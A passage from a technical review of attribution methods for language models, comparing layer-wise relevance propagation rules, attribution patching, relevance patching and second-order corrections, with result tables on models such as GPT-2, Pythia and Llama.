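They also compared the maps with sampled Shapley values for image segments. HiLRP's maps had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.53 with the Shapley values, compared with 0.14 to 0.32 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Because HiLRP differs from these methods in several rules at once, the comparison does not show how much gamma contributed.

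### One rule per operation

*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) takes the idea of basic building blocks further. Its software, DynamicLRP, attaches a rule to each of 47 elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, and follows the graph of operations that deep-learning libraries already record for backpropagation.

The computation graph stores only the values needed to compute the gradient. The derivative of $a + b$ is 1 with respect to both terms, so an addition does not store $a$ or $b$, but LRP needs their values to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP postpones this division and continues through the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute the missing ones. It then completes the postponed steps.

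In 15 architectures, including speech models and models without attention, the rules covered 99.92% of 31,465 operations. On the image classifier VGG, their faithfulness score was 1.77, compared with 1.69 for a specialised LRP implementation. In explanations of answers to questions about a text, the highest-scoring token was correct 93.7% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 95.1% for Flan-T5-large.

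For an addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest distributing relevance among the terms in proportion to their absolute values. Terms of 1 and −0.9 then get shares of 0.53 and 0.47, where LRP-0 would give 10 and −9. This prevents amplification without a $\gamma$ parameter, but the term that lowered the sum appears to support it.

### Estimating the effect of replacing an activation

Researchers also use gradients to find the parts of a language model that produce a particular behaviour. The standard experiment, activation patching, uses two prompts that differ in one respect. For example, a model that reads "Then, Tom and Anna went to the shop. Tom gave a book to" should continue with "Anna". A second prompt swaps the names. The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt but replaces one internal activation with its value from the second, and measures how much the model's preference for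 "Anna" changes.

Every component needs its own run, which is too slow for models with many thousands of components. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If $a$ is the original activation, $a'$ its replacement and $M$ the quantity of interest, the estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a)^\top\, \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

The estimate is accurate only if $M$ changes almost linearly between the two activations. It tends to fail in the residual stream, where the activations are large and pass through normalisation layers, and in the first feed-forward block of GPT-2 small.

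Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient in this formula with the factor that LRP would multiply by the activation. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested the method on eight language models, using 100 pairs of prompts like the one above. They measured the correlation between the estimated and true effects of patching. The table shows this correlation for five of the models, with attribution patching first and RelP second in each cell.

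| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP was better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models, the exception being the attention outputs of GPT-2 small. Correlation does not depend on overall scale, so a value near 1 shows that RelP ranks components well but not that its estimates have the right size.

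RelP achieved these gains without the gamma rule. It used LRP-0 in linear layers and left attention unchanged. It treated the normalisation divisor as a constant, as Ali and colleagues do. It also rewrote smooth activation functions such as GELU as the input times a factor between 0 and 1, and held that factor constant. In Qwen2 and Gemma2, which multiply activations inside their feed-forward blocks, it split the relevance equally between the two factors. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not test these changes separately.

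Another experiment used RelP to search for the internal features of Pythia-70M that make verbs agree with their subjects. The features RelP found reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as those from Integrated Gradients, which needed ten steps.

### Correcting the estimate with second derivatives

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the gradient and add the next term of the Taylor expansion. With $\delta = a' - a$ and the matrix of second derivatives $H$, the corrected estimate is

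$$\hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\, \delta$$

A program can compute $H\delta$ with one additional backward pass, without building the matrix $H$. For large changes, the method divides the path from $a$ to $a'$ into several steps and corrects the estimate at each.

The RMSNorm example shows how the two remedies differ. The original activations are again (1, 7) and the output is 2.

| Estimate | Replace with (7, 1) | Replace with (2, 14) |
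|---|---|---|
| True effect | 2.40 | 0 |
| Gradient | 3.84 | 0 |
| LRP factor, constant divisor | 2.40 | 2 |
| Second-order correction, one step | 5.68 | 0 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | 2.45 | 0 |

Swapping the two activations leaves the divisor at 5, so treating it as a constant gives the exact answer. Doubling them changes the divisor, and the rule then predicts an effect where there is none. RelP should therefore work best when a replacement activation is about as large as the original, which is plausible for prompts that differ only in the order of two names. The second-order method doesn't depend on this, but a single step can make a poor estimate worse if the change is large.

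The experiments show the same overshooting. They use the name-swapping task and a test of factual knowledge in which a random token replaces one word. The numbers below are the average errors for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
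| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

Five steps nearly removed the error for names on GPT-2 and Llama but hardly reduced it for facts. On GPT-2, one attention head that helps detect repeated names ranks seventh by true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

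Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the layers after the patched component. In the three models they examined, the second derivative through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based only on the activation function therefore miss most of the error. In a pure ReLU network, even a correction based on the whole network's second derivative would be zero at almost every input, because all the curvature is in the kinks.

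To save computation, they correct only estimates whose second-order term is large relative to the first-order one. With a threshold of 0.3 on Pythia-410M, this test caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and about a third of those had such an error.

RelP needs much less compute because it scores every component in one backward pass, while the second-order method needs additional passes for each component it corrects. Zhang and Wang left RelP out of their comparison because it scores components at a different level of detail, so we cannot tell from their results which method is more accurate.

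### Evidence on larger models

RelP's correlations were lowest on the largest model it was tested on, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2, where they ranged from 0.55 to 0.62. One model of that size isn't enough to tell whether size is the cause. The second-order tests covered models of up to 9 billion parameters, and the largest model in the AttnLRP experiments was Mixtral 8x7b. All of these are far smaller than the leading language models of 2026.

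Independent evidence is also scarce. The Berlin research groups that developed LRP also ran most of the tests that favour it on language models, including the comparison on verb agreement. The tests on language models used LRP-epsilon or LRP-0 in the linear layers, so it remains unknown whether the gamma rule would make explanations of large language models more stable or only hide evidence against the chosen word.
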